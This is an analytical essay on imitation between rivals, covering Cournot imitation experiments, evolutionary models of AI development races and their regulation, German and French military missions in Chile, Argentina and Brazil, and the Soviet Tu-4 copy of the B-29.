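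| Fravel | China, when warfare has shifted and the party is united | A strategy suited to the new kind of war | Major change if both conditions hold, otherwise delay or adjustment | Yes, party unity affects the timing |
| Fazal | Not necessarily the survivors, since few states now die | No specific prediction | Elimination adds little pressure after 1945 | Not directly |
| Sharman | States that may misjudge what wins wars | Whatever they credit with success, rightly or wrongly | Unreliably | No |

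## Models and laboratory experiments on imitation between competitors

Sharman doubts that governments can tell what wins wars. Economists can remove that difficulty by designing a market in which every competitor sees what its rivals did and how much they earned. Waltz likened states to firms, and *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Vega-Redondo 1997) models firms that copy one another. A fixed number of firms each choose how much to produce, and their total output determines the price, an arrangement known as a Cournot oligopoly. The firms tend to copy whichever of them was most successful and occasionally try something else at random. Vega-Redondo proves that in the long run they produce so much that the price falls to the cost of making one more unit, which economists call the competitive or Walrasian outcome. If every unit costs the same to make, the firms then earn no profit.

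### Two firms that copy the leader

Suppose the price is 100 minus total output, each unit costs 10 to make, and two firms each produce 30. The price is 40, so each firm earns 30 on each of 30 units, or 900. One firm then raises its output to 35. The price falls to 35, and the firm earns 875, which is less than before but more than its rival's 750. A rival that copies the top earner will therefore also produce 35, and either firm can then get ahead by raising its output again.

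| Outputs | Price | Profit of the firm that moved first | Profit of its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 30 | 40 | 900 | 900 |
| 35 and 30 | 35 | 875 | 750 |
| 35 and 35 | 30 | 700 | 700 |
| 40 and 35 | 25 | 600 | 525 |
| 40 and 40 | 20 | 400 | 400 |
| 45 and 40 | 15 | 225 | 200 |
| 45 and 45 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Both firms sell at the same price, so the gap between their profits equals the margin per unit times the difference in their outputs. As long as the price exceeds the cost, the firm that produces more earns more. The process stops at 45 each, because a firm that raised its output to 50 would lose 250 while its rival lost 225. It doesn't easily reverse, either. A firm that cut back from 45 to 40 would earn 200 instead of nothing, but its rival would earn 225, so the firm would copy its rival and return to 45.

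A firm that compared its profit with its own earlier profit would have reversed the first move. When both firms produce 30, neither can earn more by changing its output alone, so this is the Cournot–Nash equilibrium. If they could agree to produce 22.5 each, they would each earn 1,012.50. The firms ruin each other because they judge a practice by which of them earns more, even though neither wants to harm the other or come first. This is a mistake for firms, but it may not be for states. A government that fears attack may reasonably prefer a payoff of 875 against its rival's 750 to a payoff of 900 for both, if the lead makes it safer.

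Elimination can favour the same conduct as copying. Schaffer shows in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a firm with market power can give up some profit and still outlast its competitors if it hurts them more than itself. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper 2001) extends Vega-Redondo's result to other kinds of competition, including contests in which rivals spend resources to win a prize. These contests resemble an arms race more than a product market does, because the spending is largely wasted if every rival does it.

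Identical firms could also match each other without copying. Two firms that each worked out their own best output would both settle at 30, and two that colluded would both produce 22.5. An observer would have to look at how much the firms produced to tell whether they had copied each other.

### What players copied in the laboratory

In *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (1997), a draft of an article published in 1999, Huck, Normann and Oechssler tested whether people behave like Vega-Redondo's firms. They recruited 120 people at Humboldt University in Berlin, put them in markets of four for 40 rounds, and paid them according to their profits. Total output would be 79.2 in the Cournot–Nash equilibrium and 99 in the competitive outcome. The experimenters varied what players knew about the market and one another.

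Players who knew the market's demand and costs, but saw only their rivals' combined output, produced about 83 units in total over the last 20 rounds. Players with the same knowledge who also saw each rival's output and profit produced about 92. A third set saw their rivals' results but knew only that the market was the same for everyone, that it would not change, and that the price fell as output rose. They produced about 96. Seeing rivals' success therefore made players compete harder, while understanding the market made them compete less.

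Two results from the experiment fit less well. Players who saw their rivals' results but knew nothing about the market produced about 139 units, far more than imitation predicts, and lost money in nearly every round. Huck and colleagues suspected that some of them had not understood the situation. In another market, one player produced the maximum or close to it in 18 of the last 20 rounds, and two others responded by producing nothing. The experimenters excluded this group as an outlier and report that including it would not change their main results. But states also try to drive competitors out, and in this market that made the competitors less alike.

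When players had full information, 16 of 24 moved at least partly towards the output that would have been best for themselves, and only six were significantly influenced by the most profitable rival. A few committed imitators may have been enough to push the whole market towards the competitive outcome.

Players can also copy someone other than the top earner. Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans (2002), in *Imitation and Belief Learning in an Oligopoly Experiment*, studied three rules that players might follow in markets of three firms. In theory, copying the most successful firm should lead to the competitive outcome. Copying an "exemplary" firm, one whose output would be best for everyone if all produced the same amount, should lead to collusion. Predicting the others' choices and responding to them should lead to the Cournot–Nash equilibrium. Offerman and colleagues gave players different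 information to encourage each rule and report that the results largely matched these predictions.

The effect of imitation also depends on whether players copy their own opponents or people elsewhere. In *Imitation*, a 2003 draft of an article published in 2007, Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler had 162 people in Bonn play for 60 rounds in groups of three. Players chose among five outputs between 20 and 40 without knowing how the market worked. Some saw the choices and profits of their direct opponents, some saw those of players in the same position in other groups, and some saw both. The Cournot–Nash output was 30 and the competitive output was 40. Average output was 33.0 for players who saw their opponents, 30.3 for those who saw their counterparts in other groups, and 31.7 for those who saw both.

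A player who overproduces hurts opponents in the same market more than himself, so he looks successful to them, but to players in another market he looks like someone who earned less than he could have. Resende-Santos expects threatened states to copy the latest great-power victor, which is often not the rival they fear. If the laboratory result carries over to states, copying a victor outside the rivalry should intensify it less than copying the rival. However, the Bonn players copied more readily when they watched their direct opponents.

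Players in the Bonn experiment also imitated less than the theory predicts. In the experimenters' simulation, players who watched their opponents and copied the most successful choice four times out of five produced 37.7 on average, compared with 33.0 for the real players. Real players followed the rule of copying the best in roughly half to three-fifths of their decisions, compared with 35 percent for simulated players who chose at random. About one in ten real players followed it more than 80 percent of the time. Players were more likely to copy when there was a bigger gap between their own profit and the best one they saw.

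### Longer games and unequal firms

The earlier experiments, at forty or sixty rounds, were too short to show where imitation leads. In *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2015), players who saw one another's outputs and profits played 1,200 rounds. They reached highly competitive outputs within the first 50, as in the earlier experiments, but after about 100 rounds they began to cut back, and eventually they colluded to a considerable degree. They had largely stopped copying whoever earned the most and had begun to match one another's output. Matching is also imitation, but it rewards restraint, because a player who cuts output can expect the others to follow, and one who raises it gains only briefly.

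Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, a comment on that study, repeated the long game with 12 people in pairs and 24 in groups of four. Three of the six pairs sustained the output that was best for both, and the other three settled near the Cournot–Nash equilibrium. None of the groups of four colluded permanently, and their average output stayed above the equilibrium to the end. Six markets of each size is a small sample, but the result agrees with many shorter experiments in which four firms were usually enough to prevent collusion. For two great powers, this is the most encouraging evidence in the literature. However, the pairs had hundreds of low-stakes rounds to learn that overproducing was costing them money, and states rarely have so many chances.

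Vega-Redondo's proof requires identical firms. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, show that it fails if costs differ even slightly, because any outcome in which all firms choose the same output will then occur some of the time in the long run. But when they ran the experiment with unequal costs, players still came close to the competitive outcome. Larger differences may matter more. Huck and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Rassenti and others with five firms, in which the least efficient firm had a marginal cost parameter nine times that of the most efficient. Output in that experiment never settled. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so they don't show how much cost inequality prevents convergence.

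### Evolutionary models of an AI race

*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020) applies the idea of copying the successful to AI development. In its model, teams race in pairs through a number of development steps, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A safe team takes precautions that reduce its payoff and advances one step at a time. An unsafe team skips the precautions and advances faster, but it risks a disaster that would wipe out its gains. A third kind of team starts safe and then does whatever its opponent did last.

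Teams then compare results. A team with payoff A that meets one with payoff B adopts the other's strategy with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(−b(B − A)))

where b measures how strongly success influences copying. If the payoffs are equal, p is one half. If b(B − A) is 2, p is about 0.88, and if it is −2, p is about 0.12, so teams sometimes copy a less successful one by mistake. When b is close to zero, copying is nearly random, and when b is very large, a team practically always copies the better performer and never the worse. The Bonn finding that people copy more readily when the gap is larger gives this rule some support.

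Unsafe conduct spreads most easily when the race is short, because the final prize then far outweighs what the teams earn along the way. Han and colleagues measure payoffs per unit of time, so finishing sooner makes the prize worth more. A simplified example ignores the smaller earnings and the cost of precautions, and assumes that unsafe teams are one and a half times as fast. Two safe teams share the prize and get a payoff of 1 each. If r is the probability of disaster, an unsafe team that beats a safe one gets 3(1 − r), the safe team gets nothing, and two unsafe teams get 1.5(1 − r) each.

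Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones whenever r is above one third. But copying favours safety only when r is above about 78 percent, where a safe strategy earns more on average than an unsafe one against an even mix of opponents. Between these two values, teams tend to become unsafe even though they would all be better off safe. Han and colleagues see a case for regulation in this range. Below one third, the gain in speed outweighs the expected loss from disasters, so forcing teams to be safe would make them worse off. That conclusion depends on counting only the teams' own payoffs, and might not hold if a disaster also killed bystanders.

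At a risk of 70 percent, the model closely resembles the output example. An unsafe team that meets a safe one gets 0.9, less than the 1 it would have got by staying safe, and its opponent gets nothing. If there are only two teams, the safe one sees its rival doing better and is likely to copy it, after which both get 0.45. In a large population, a lone unsafe team does slightly worse than the average safe team, because most safe teams are racing each other. Unsafe teams do better than safe ones only once accidents or mistaken copying have raised their share to about 18 percent. After that, each team that switches lowers the payoff of staying safe for the rest.

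Matching a rival's moves does not help much in a short race. Against an unsafe rival, a team that starts safe falls behind on the first step, and it stays behind and misses the prize even if it then becomes unsafe. Matching worked in the 1,200-round markets because players earned something in every round and could lose a few without much harm. When the prize is far off, earnings along the way matter more, and so does the chance that others will catch an unsafe team and penalise it. Han and colleagues find that, under some conditions in these long races, teams take fewer risks than would be best for the common good.

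Later work on the model is mostly about what would make safety spread. In a 2021 paper on incentives, the same four researchers found that punishing unsafe teams can help in the dangerous range, but can also suppress useful risk-taking outside it. Their 2022 paper on voluntary safety commitments found that pledges can avoid this over-regulation if someone penalises those who break them. Cimpeanu and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings*, placed the teams in networks where a few have many more connections than the rest. This reduced the conflict between private and common interest, and suggests that regulators could influence many developers through a few prominent ones. Buscemi and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Trust AI Regulation?*, had language models play developers, regulators and users, and found them less trusting and less cooperative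 than the agents in the standard mathematical model.

A race can become unsafe without any imitation. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) assumes that each team calculates its own best level of precaution. In the model, more teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger. The danger also increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities, much as the Berlin players competed harder when they saw their rivals' results.

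### Why states may behave differently

These models describe large populations or very long periods, whereas a rivalry between two states happens once, so a result that holds for most of a thousand simulated races leaves much uncertain about a single real one. A market can also repeat a bad round, and a simulated team can play again after a disaster, but a state that loses a major war may have no later chance to use what it learned.

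States also lack the information that leads players to copy each other in the laboratory. In the Berlin experiment, only players who saw each rival's profit after every round could copy the top earner. A general staff can see a rival's new brigades but must guess how they would perform. Rival states differ in wealth, geography and allies far more than the firms in most of these experiments do, so a practice that helps one state may not help another.

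Most importantly, states can negotiate, whereas players in the laboratory did not know whom they were facing and had no way to make promises or check that others kept them. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships and scrapped vessels that they had built or begun. The agreement lasted until the end of 1936, after Japan had given notice that it would leave. States can therefore bargain their way out of the trap in the output example, but only while each can verify what the others are doing and prefers the limits to an open race.

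None of this work can test whether regime type matters, because the firms and teams have no domestic politics, such as legislatures that can delay a change of course or rulers who fear a coup. The models show that imitation can drive competitors to an outcome they would all prefer to avoid, but they assume that all competitors follow the same rules for deciding what to copy. Historical evidence is needed to determine whether democracies and autocracies do so.

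## Case histories: Chile, Argentina and Brazil, 1870 to 1930

Chile, Argentina and Brazil were wary neighbours with poorly organised armies, and between 1885 and 1920 each sought European help to build a better one. Resende-Santos uses them as the main test of his theory that threatened states copy the latest great-power victor. No great power imposed a model on them, and their political systems differed. If he is right, each country should have reformed after a rival's threatening move, and the most endangered should have changed the most. He leaves out domestic causes because they fall outside his theory. Camacho Arango (2011), in *Síntesis y perspectiva de los estudios de transferencias militares europeas en Suramérica*, objects that attention to foreign dangers should not obscure the importance of domestic ones.

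### What there was to copy

The German army that beat France in 1870–71 called up a class of young men each year, trained them for three years (two for most of them from 1893) and sent them home as reservists who could be recalled for many years. It could therefore keep a moderate force in peacetime and multiply it within weeks. Each army corps had its own district, where it recruited its regiments, stored their equipment and called back its reservists. Moltke's general staff, which drew its officers from the War Academy in Berlin, planned the mobilisation.

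Resende-Santos (2007), in *Arms and States in Nineteenth-Century South America*, treats conscription and the general staff as the most distinctive parts of the German and French systems, and looks for them in the South American armies. He pays little attention to how faithful the copies were, since the South Americans hired German and French officers to direct the work. This is a reasonable way to establish that emulation took place, but it is less useful for judging how far an army changes when foreigners run its schools, which is mainly what his critics dispute.

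Madrid's *Military Professionalization and the Decline of Revolts in South America* describes South American armies around 1880 that filled their ranks in wartime by seizing men in towns and villages, and that promoted officers for their political connections. In 1893 the Argentine war ministry reported that only 30 of the country's roughly 1,400 army officers had advanced training or had graduated from a military academy.

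### Chile and the two Körners

Chile beat Peru and Bolivia in the War of the Pacific (1879–83) and took nitrate-rich territory from both. Although it had won, Chile was the first to seek foreign help. The war had been the first real test of its army's organisation, and Camacho Arango reports that organisational failures led to losses of men and equipment and began a period of self-criticism among officers. Chile also had more land to guard, resentful neighbours to the north and a richer rival across the Andes.

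Captain Emil Körner, a Saxon artillery officer, arrived in Chile in 1885 on a five-year contract to teach tactics, military history and map-making. France had been the more obvious choice, since Chile had sent officers there since the 1840s and had hired a small French mission in 1858. Germany's envoy in Santiago told Berlin that the Chileans preferred France because it was republican, Catholic and Latin, and because educated Chileans knew some French and visited Paris. The hiring of Körner is good evidence for Resende-Santos, because Chile chose the winner of the last great war despite its sympathy for France. A reviewer quoted in *Prussianizing Latin American Militaries* (2009) adds that all three countries had already adopted British naval practices, so they seem to have chosen the leading power in each service.

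Körner helped found a war academy and reopen a school for non-commissioned officers, but his early influence was smaller than his later reputation suggests. Ibarrola Zamora argues in *Las reformas de las fuerzas chilenas de tierra* that President José Manuel Balmaceda's army reforms of the late 1880s set aside Körner's first measures and did not follow the Prussian model. Balmaceda gave priority to the navy and to fortifying two ports.

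In the civil war of 1891, Körner joined the forces of Congress, which defeated President Balmaceda. The victors made Körner a general and chief of the general staff, and expelled the officers who had stayed loyal to the president. With few opponents left, Körner brought over a German mission in 1895. Historians' counts of its size range from 31 to 37 officers. Chile bought Krupp artillery and 100,000 Mauser rifles in the 1890s, sent about 130 officers to Germany between 1895 and 1913, and in 1900 became the first Latin American country to adopt universal military service.

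Camacho Arango therefore argues that Körner in 1885 resembled the other foreign instructors who had passed through South America during the century, and that he had the power to remake an army only as a general in the 1890s. Academia de Historia Militar's *De la Profesionalización a la Guerra Fría* (2023) still dates German influence from 1885. But Germany's envoy wrote in 1911 that German policy towards the Chilean army was almost twenty years old, which would place its start after the civil war.

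### Argentina's German mission

Argentina was richer than Chile but slower to reform its army. Its economy grew by about 5 percent a year between 1870 and 1914, yet it relied on its old army for a decade after Chile began reforming. Resende-Santos (2007), in *Military Emulation in Argentina, 1895–1930*, says the reasons were not financial. Argentina did buy weapons, including 60,000 Mauser rifles in 1889. In 1894, when tension with Chile was high, it bought enough equipment, according to a senior official, to "burn half of Chile".

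Training and organisation came later. In 1896 Argentina assembled its first conscripts for a couple of months in camp, and the war minister, Guillermo Villanueva, warned that armies could no longer be improvised. Two years later the journalist Ernesto Quesada complained that the military balance favoured the "Chilean hordes". In 1899, as the border dispute grew more bitter, the government asked Germany for instructors. Germany ended up training both sides. According to White, in *German Influence in the Argentine Army (1900–1945)*, it did not want to offend Chile but could not resist the prospect of arms contracts.

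The mission consisted of five officers under General Alfred Arent. Argentina's War Academy opened in 1900 with a German director and German teachers, and officers soon had to attend it to reach the rank of major. German instructors also wrote new army regulations and designed the programme of universal service that Argentina enacted in 1901, a year after Chile. By 1910 Argentina could field 250,000 men if needed. It had officially adopted German doctrine and field manuals in 1907 and reshaped its general staff to be more like Germany's. Its soldiers wore the Prussian helmet and marched in goose-step.

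Accounts differ on how many Argentines trained in Germany. White writes that 30 to 60 officers went each year after 1905, while Madrid gives a total of 150 to 175. White may be counting short visits to manoeuvres along with long postings. The officers learned more in Germany than they could have from five instructors in Buenos Aires, and many later ran Argentina's military schools.

### Brazil's delay and its turn to France

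Brazil had the largest army of the three and changed it least before the First World War. Its officers had overthrown Emperor Pedro II in 1889 and founded a republic that gave the states wide powers. São Paulo and Minas Gerais built up militias that gradually became better trained and armed than the federal army. São Paulo hired French instructors for its force in 1906, thirteen years before the federal government did the same.

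Brazil's federal army had good reasons to reform. It destroyed Canudos, a religious settlement in the poor interior of Bahia, in 1897, but only on its fourth expedition. It then faced a dispute with Bolivia over the rubber territory of Acre and a worsening rivalry with Argentina. Brazil bought several hundred thousand Mauser rifles in the early 1900s and sent officers to serve in the German army, but it hired no foreign mission. The returning officers rewrote manuals along German lines, published articles and taught cadets. Brazil passed a conscription law in 1908 but did not hold its first draft until 1916, fifteen years after Argentina's law.

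Brazil joined the war against Germany in 1917, and after the armistice it hired a French mission of 36 officers under General Maurice Gamelin, who would command the French army in 1940. Brazil promised not to seek missions from other countries and to give preference to French arms. In return, France promised not to send missions elsewhere without Brazil's approval. The French officers began with the advanced schools and worked down to cadet training.

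Brazil still saw Argentina as its rival. Duval, Brazil's military attaché in Buenos Aires from 1916 to 1920, wrote a book on Argentina as a military power. Camacho Arango considers the book and Duval's reports important in shaping Brazilian military policy between the wars.

| Year | Reform | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1885 | Chile hires Körner | Victory over Peru and Bolivia, which exposed the army's faults |
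| 1895 | Chile hires a large German mission | Argentine arms purchases in 1889 and 1894; Chile's own civil war |
| 1896 | Argentina trains its first conscripts | Chile's new mission |
| 1899 | Argentina hires a German mission | War scare with Chile in 1898 |
| 1900 | Chile adopts universal service | Argentina's mission |
| 1901 | Argentina adopts universal service | Chile's law |
| 1908 | Brazil passes a conscription law, unused until 1916 | Argentina's reforms; Canudos and Acre |
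| 1919 | Brazil contracts for a French mission | Germany's defeat; reports on Argentina's army |

### What the timing supports

Most of these dates are consistent with fear spreading from Chile to Argentina and then to Brazil. The review *Prussianizing Latin American Militaries* describes Resende-Santos's main achievement as showing how strongly each country reacted to the other two. Chile's and Argentina's conscription laws are only a year apart, though Argentina already had its own experiment of 1896 to build on.

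The start of the chain depends on whether one dates Körner's influence in Chile from 1885 or 1895. If Chile's emulation began in 1885, Argentina spent ten years ignoring a dangerous neighbour's reform that it had the means to match, which is hard to square with a theory in which the degree of danger determines how quickly states emulate. If it began in 1895, Argentina reacted almost at once, but then Chile's reform owes a great deal to a civil war, and Resende-Santos has excluded causes of that kind. He could reply that the border dispute gave Chile the motive in 1895 and the civil war merely removed the obstacles. That reading of the Chilean case seems right to me only if obstacles matter, in which case the theory should include them.

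The danger of war between Chile and Argentina fell sharply in May 1902, when they signed treaties that provided for arbitration and limited their navies. Argentina nevertheless deepened its German training, sending officers abroad every year from 1905 and adopting the German manuals in 1907. Its growing rivalry with Brazil may explain this. The War Academy may also explain it, because officers who owed their promotion to German methods had reason to want more German training whether or not a neighbour posed a threat.

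### What the choice of model supports

Resende-Santos's theory predicts Brazil's choice of France in 1919, since France had just won the First World War. But Brazil had few alternatives and would probably have hired the French even if it had not cared who won. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to send military missions abroad, Brazil had been on the Allied side, and France was eager to replace Germany as a supplier of instructors and guns.

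Argentina had stayed neutral in the First World War and had more freedom. General José Félix Uriburu, who had served in Germany before 1914, still called the German army "the most perfect military organization the world has ever seen" after its defeat. He became inspector general in 1923 and recruited former German officers on private, oral contracts to get around the Treaty of Versailles. By 1924 there were six, drawing up plans, writing regulations and training officers. When France protested, Uriburu replied that Argentina had not signed the treaty. Chile sent some officers to study in Paris after the war but also took back one of its pre-war German instructors.

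The two armies that Germany had trained most thoroughly thus kept learning from it after its defeat. Resende-Santos could fairly answer that Germany had held off a larger coalition for four years, so its defeat did not discredit its methods. An Argentine officer might well have thought so. But that answer replaces the simple rule of copying the latest victor with a professional judgement about who fights best, and the officers making that judgement had served in German regiments when young.

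Peru, which is not among Resende-Santos's three cases, is harder for his theory to explain. It had lost territory to Chile and had good reason to fear it, yet in 1896 it hired a French mission, a quarter of a century after France's defeat by Prussia. The choice may have mattered less than it appears, because the French army had by then adopted much of the Prussian system. Peru may also have had no alternative. It had employed at least one German instructor in the 1880s, but Camacho Arango suggests that Germany had since lost interest. Germany turned down many South American requests before 1914, so the model a country adopted depended partly on who was willing to teach it.

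### How deep the reforms went

Armies can decide to copy a foreign system and then fail to put it into practice. Grauer (2015), in *Moderating Diffusion*, attributes this to resistance inside the armed forces. He argues that the important parts of a way of fighting are hard to see from outside, so an army needs a great deal of information from the state it is copying. Powerful officers who dislike the new system can restrict that flow, for example by opposing missions or exchanges, and the army ends up with a partial version or none. Grauer tests the argument on Chile, Argentina and Brazil.

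His theory fits the order in which the three countries reformed. Chile had expelled a large group of officers in 1891, and Körner met little opposition afterwards. In Argentina, White describes an older generation that admired France and resented the German preference for practical experience over theory. The Germans tried to win these men over with honours and decorations, and the younger officers mocked them. Brazil had no German mission to teach what manuals leave out, and relied on a small number of returning officers to persuade the rest.

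Chile should therefore be the clearest success, but *The Grand Illusion* (Sater and Herwig 1999) argues from archives in five countries that it adopted only the most superficial aspects of the German military ethos and created a large but ineffective army. Sater and Herwig report that soldiers were badly fed and poorly equipped, morale was low and corruption was widespread. Some German instructors contributed to the corruption by seeking profits from arms sales and land deals. The book concludes that German institutions did not suit Chile, and that political infighting and greed made matters worse. The encyclopedia entry *Körner, Emil (1846–1920)* likewise describes the army Körner left in 1910 as "superficially" a copy of the Kaiser's.

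If Sater and Herwig are right, a foreign system can fail even after its opponents have been removed, because an army also needs honest suppliers and a legislature that will pay for the units it has authorised. Their findings also fit Farrell's view that armies copy most closely what outsiders can see. Colombia hired its first Chilean mission in 1907 partly because a 1905 military review in Santiago had impressed its envoy, Rafael Uribe Uribe, though a review shows little about how an army is fed.

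Alarcón (2015), in *‚Referenzgesellschaft‘ als semantisches Konstrukt*, gives a milder account, in which Chileans selected and reinterpreted German ideas to deal with their own problems at home and abroad. On this view, some of the differences from the German model were deliberate, so a difference does not necessarily show that the Chileans misunderstood the model.

None of the three armies fought a major foreign war between its reform and 1930, so neither side can cite battlefield results. The closest test was the Chaco War of 1932–35, which Bolivia lost to Paraguay. Bolivia had employed a German mission under Major Hans Kundt before 1914, and Kundt returned to command its army in the war. But Bolivia was much poorer than Chile, and Madrid describes its military transformation as largely illusory, so its defeat is weak evidence of how the Chilean army Körner trained would have performed.

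### Export revenue and revolts

Madrid agrees with Resende-Santos that the threat of war made stronger armies necessary, and counts 31 militarised disputes between South American states from 1884 to 1918. He adds that governments could act on the threat only because exports gave them the money. The real value of exports rose almost tenfold between the early 1870s and the late 1920s. Chile and Argentina, which had both strong exports and a dangerous rival, made the largest military investments. Bolivia had a claim against Chile but too little revenue to pursue it.

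Resende-Santos's choice of cases partly conceals the effect of money on military emulation. Chile, Argentina and Brazil had the strongest armies on the continent and were among the countries best able to pay for them, so money seems to explain little of the difference among the three. Adding Bolivia, Ecuador and Paraguay makes the effect much easier to see.

| | Chile | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
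| Average army, 1870–99 | 9,400 | 11,600 | 28,300 |
| Average army, 1900–29 | 24,900 | 29,000 | 38,100 |
| Growth | 165% | 150% | 35% |
| Index of appointment by merit, 1870–99 | 1.59 | 3.34 | 2.73 |
| Index of appointment by merit, 1900–29 | 2.92 | 3.34 | 2.73 |
| Major revolts from outside the state, 1870–99 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Major revolts from outside the state, 1900–29 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Madrid's figures on army size fit Resende-Santos's argument well, since the two most hostile neighbours expanded their armies most. More surprisingly, the index of merit rises steeply in Chile but does not change in Argentina, despite the War Academy and its rule on promotion. Madrid advises caution with this index, which rests on later experts' judgements and may reflect an army's formal rules more than its habits. Still, it gives some support to Grauer's theory and casts some doubt on the claim that Chile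 changed only on the surface.

Governments also wanted protection from their own citizens. In Chile and Peru, irregular forces had defeated government troops in civil wars, and Camacho Arango thinks those defeats created a better opportunity for radical reform than the foreign war had. Argentina sought German help against revolutions as well as neighbours. In Brazil, the Canudos rebellion embarrassed the army more than any foreign power had.

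The content of the reforms helps to separate fear of revolt from fear of neighbouring states as motives. Better officers and rifles are useful against both threats, but universal conscription is a strange choice for a government that mainly fears revolt, because it trains a large part of the male population to use weapons and then sends them home. Chile and Argentina adopted it when they were close to war with each other, which suggests that they chose at least this part of the model because of the foreign threat.

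Madrid finds that, whatever the motive for building up armies, rebellions led from outside the state fell from 22 a decade between 1830 and 1899 to nine a decade between 1900 and 1929. In a statistical model of ten countries over the whole century, an additional 10,000 soldiers are associated with about 30 percent fewer such revolts a year, after controlling for exports, railways, foreign disputes and other factors. Peaceful countries may also have found it easier to build armies, so part of the relationship could run the other way.

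### Three political systems

All three countries were oligarchies that held elections, so comparing them cannot show whether a democracy copies differently from a dictatorship. They differed mainly in who held power. Chile had a strong presidency until 1891, after which Congress dominated and cabinets fell often. Argentina had a powerful president, and its elections were managed until a 1912 reform introduced the secret ballot. Brazil went from a monarchy to a federal republic in which the governors of the richest states had great influence.

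Chile kept its German instructors through its change of political system and gave them more authority afterwards. Argentina also kept its German connection after its electoral reform of 1912, but Hipólito Yrigoyen, the first president elected under the new rules, spent little on the army. He also promoted officers who had taken part in his party's earlier revolts over others who had stayed loyal to their duties. According to the officers whose complaints White's account draws on, this more democratic government weakened promotion by merit.

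Federalism was probably the main reason for Brazil's delay. A national draft would have strengthened the federal army against the state militias, and the governors could remember that this army had overthrown the last regime. Brazil also faced less immediate danger than Chile or Argentina did around 1900, so its delay fits Resende-Santos's theory as well. São Paulo's use of French instructors supports the political explanation, because it shows that a Brazilian government could organise a foreign mission in 1906 when it controlled the force that would benefit.

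Military reform also affected politics. Argentina's electoral law of 1912 based the voter list on the military register, so conscription helped to create a mass electorate. In Uruguay and Colombia, opposition leaders who believed a professional army could not be beaten persuaded their followers to give up plans for revolt.

### Civilian control

Stronger armies did not obey civilians more reliably. Madrid counts about seven coups and other revolts by insiders per decade in South America before 1900 and about six afterwards, and he finds no consistent relationship between these revolts and his measures of military strength. Professional armies could defeat rebels from outside their ranks, but not their own officers. Training may even have encouraged officers to revolt by making them more confident in their own competence and less respectful of politicians. Frederick Nunn, in *Yesterday's Soldiers*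 (1983), argues that European training never suited these officers' societies, and traces the military regimes of the 1960s and 1970s to the professional outlook it left behind.

In Chile, officers drove President Arturo Alessandri from office in September 1924. In Argentina, Uriburu overthrew Yrigoyen on 6 September 1930. Uriburu's war minister, chief of police and two other close aides had all trained in Germany before the First World War. White reports that the German advisers had been telling Argentine officers how badly democracy was working in Germany. But Uriburu also borrowed ideas from Italian and French nationalists, and a larger group of officers, under General Agustín Justo, wanted a brief coup and a return to the existing constitution. Yrigoyen's treatment of the army and the onset of the Depression gave both groups grievances unrelated to Germany.

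Brazil's history makes it even harder to blame the German model for military coups. Bitencourt's *Brazil* describes officers who had claimed a right to moderate politics since the coup of 1889, well before any foreign mission reached the federal army. In October 1930, seven weeks after Uriburu's coup, Brazilian commanders removed President Washington Luís during an armed revolt. French officers had been training their army for ten years by then.

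## Engineering and intelligence records: Soviet copies of American technology

Historians still disagree about how German the Chilean army became, partly because nobody can measure an officer corps. Copying is easier to establish with hardware, because engineers can compare two aircraft part by part, and the orders and lists of technology to acquire sometimes survive. The Soviet Union's copies of American technology are among the best-documented examples between hostile states with opposite political systems.

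### The B-29 and the Tu-4

In 1944 the United States began attacking Japan with the B-29, the most advanced heavy bomber of the war. The Soviet Union's newest four-engined bomber, the Pe-8, was an older design, and Soviet factories built fewer than a hundred. Three B-29s in trouble after raids landed near Vladivostok that year, and the Soviet government, still neutral towards Japan, kept them. Amusing Planet's *The Soviet Bomber That Was Reverse Engineered From Stolen American B-29s* (2020) names the bombers as *Arnold Special*, *Ding How* and *Ramp Tramp*. The Soviets interned the crews for months before releasing them into Iran, according to The National Interest's *One of America's Most Dangerous Bombers Also Flew for Russia and China*.

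Andrei Tupolev, the leading Soviet bomber designer, was already working on an aircraft comparable to the B-29, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* describes his project as behind schedule and lacking essential bombing and navigation equipment. Aleksandr Golovanov, who commanded the Soviet long-range bombers, reputedly suggested copying the B-29 instead, and in June 1945 Stalin ordered Tupolev to do it. Tupolev's engineers took one B-29 apart in the reverse of Boeing's assembly order and assigned each part to a factory. They kept a second intact for reference and used the third for training and test flights, according to Warfare History Network.

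Popular histories differ on the scale of the Tu-4 project. *Soviet Tupolev Tu-4 Bomber* (Mike's Research, 2023) gives 900 factories and research institutes and 105,000 drawings, while *Tupolev Tu-4* (MiGFlug) gives 105,000 parts and about 40,000 drawings. The 105,000 figure is probably mislabeled in one of them.

Even a supposedly exact copy of the B-29 needed engineers who could have designed a bomber themselves. The B-29's aluminium skin was one sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 millimetres) thick, but Soviet mills rolled sheet only in metric gauges. Thicker sheet throughout would have added weight and thinner sheet would have weakened the aircraft, so the engineers varied the thickness between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres. They also converted every bolt to metric units, and Soviet industry had to learn to make several new alloys. The prototype weighed about 340 kilograms more than a B-29, a difference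 of less than one percent.

Tupolev used Soviet engines, cannon, radios and identification equipment, which tells friendly forces that an aircraft is theirs. An American identification set would have been useless to the Soviet air force. The engine came from Arkady Shvetsov's design bureau, which had been working on an 18-cylinder engine since 1938, starting from an American Wright engine that the Soviet Union built under licence. The B-29's engine was also a Wright, so the two were related, but through a licence bought years before the bombers landed.

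Other parts of the copy were more literal than engineering required. Tupolev ordered his staff to reproduce a repair patch and the exact interior paint scheme. According to MiGFlug, he did so partly to show the secret police that nobody had disobeyed Stalin. They had imprisoned him from 1937 to 1941, and a designer with less to fear would presumably have left out the patch.

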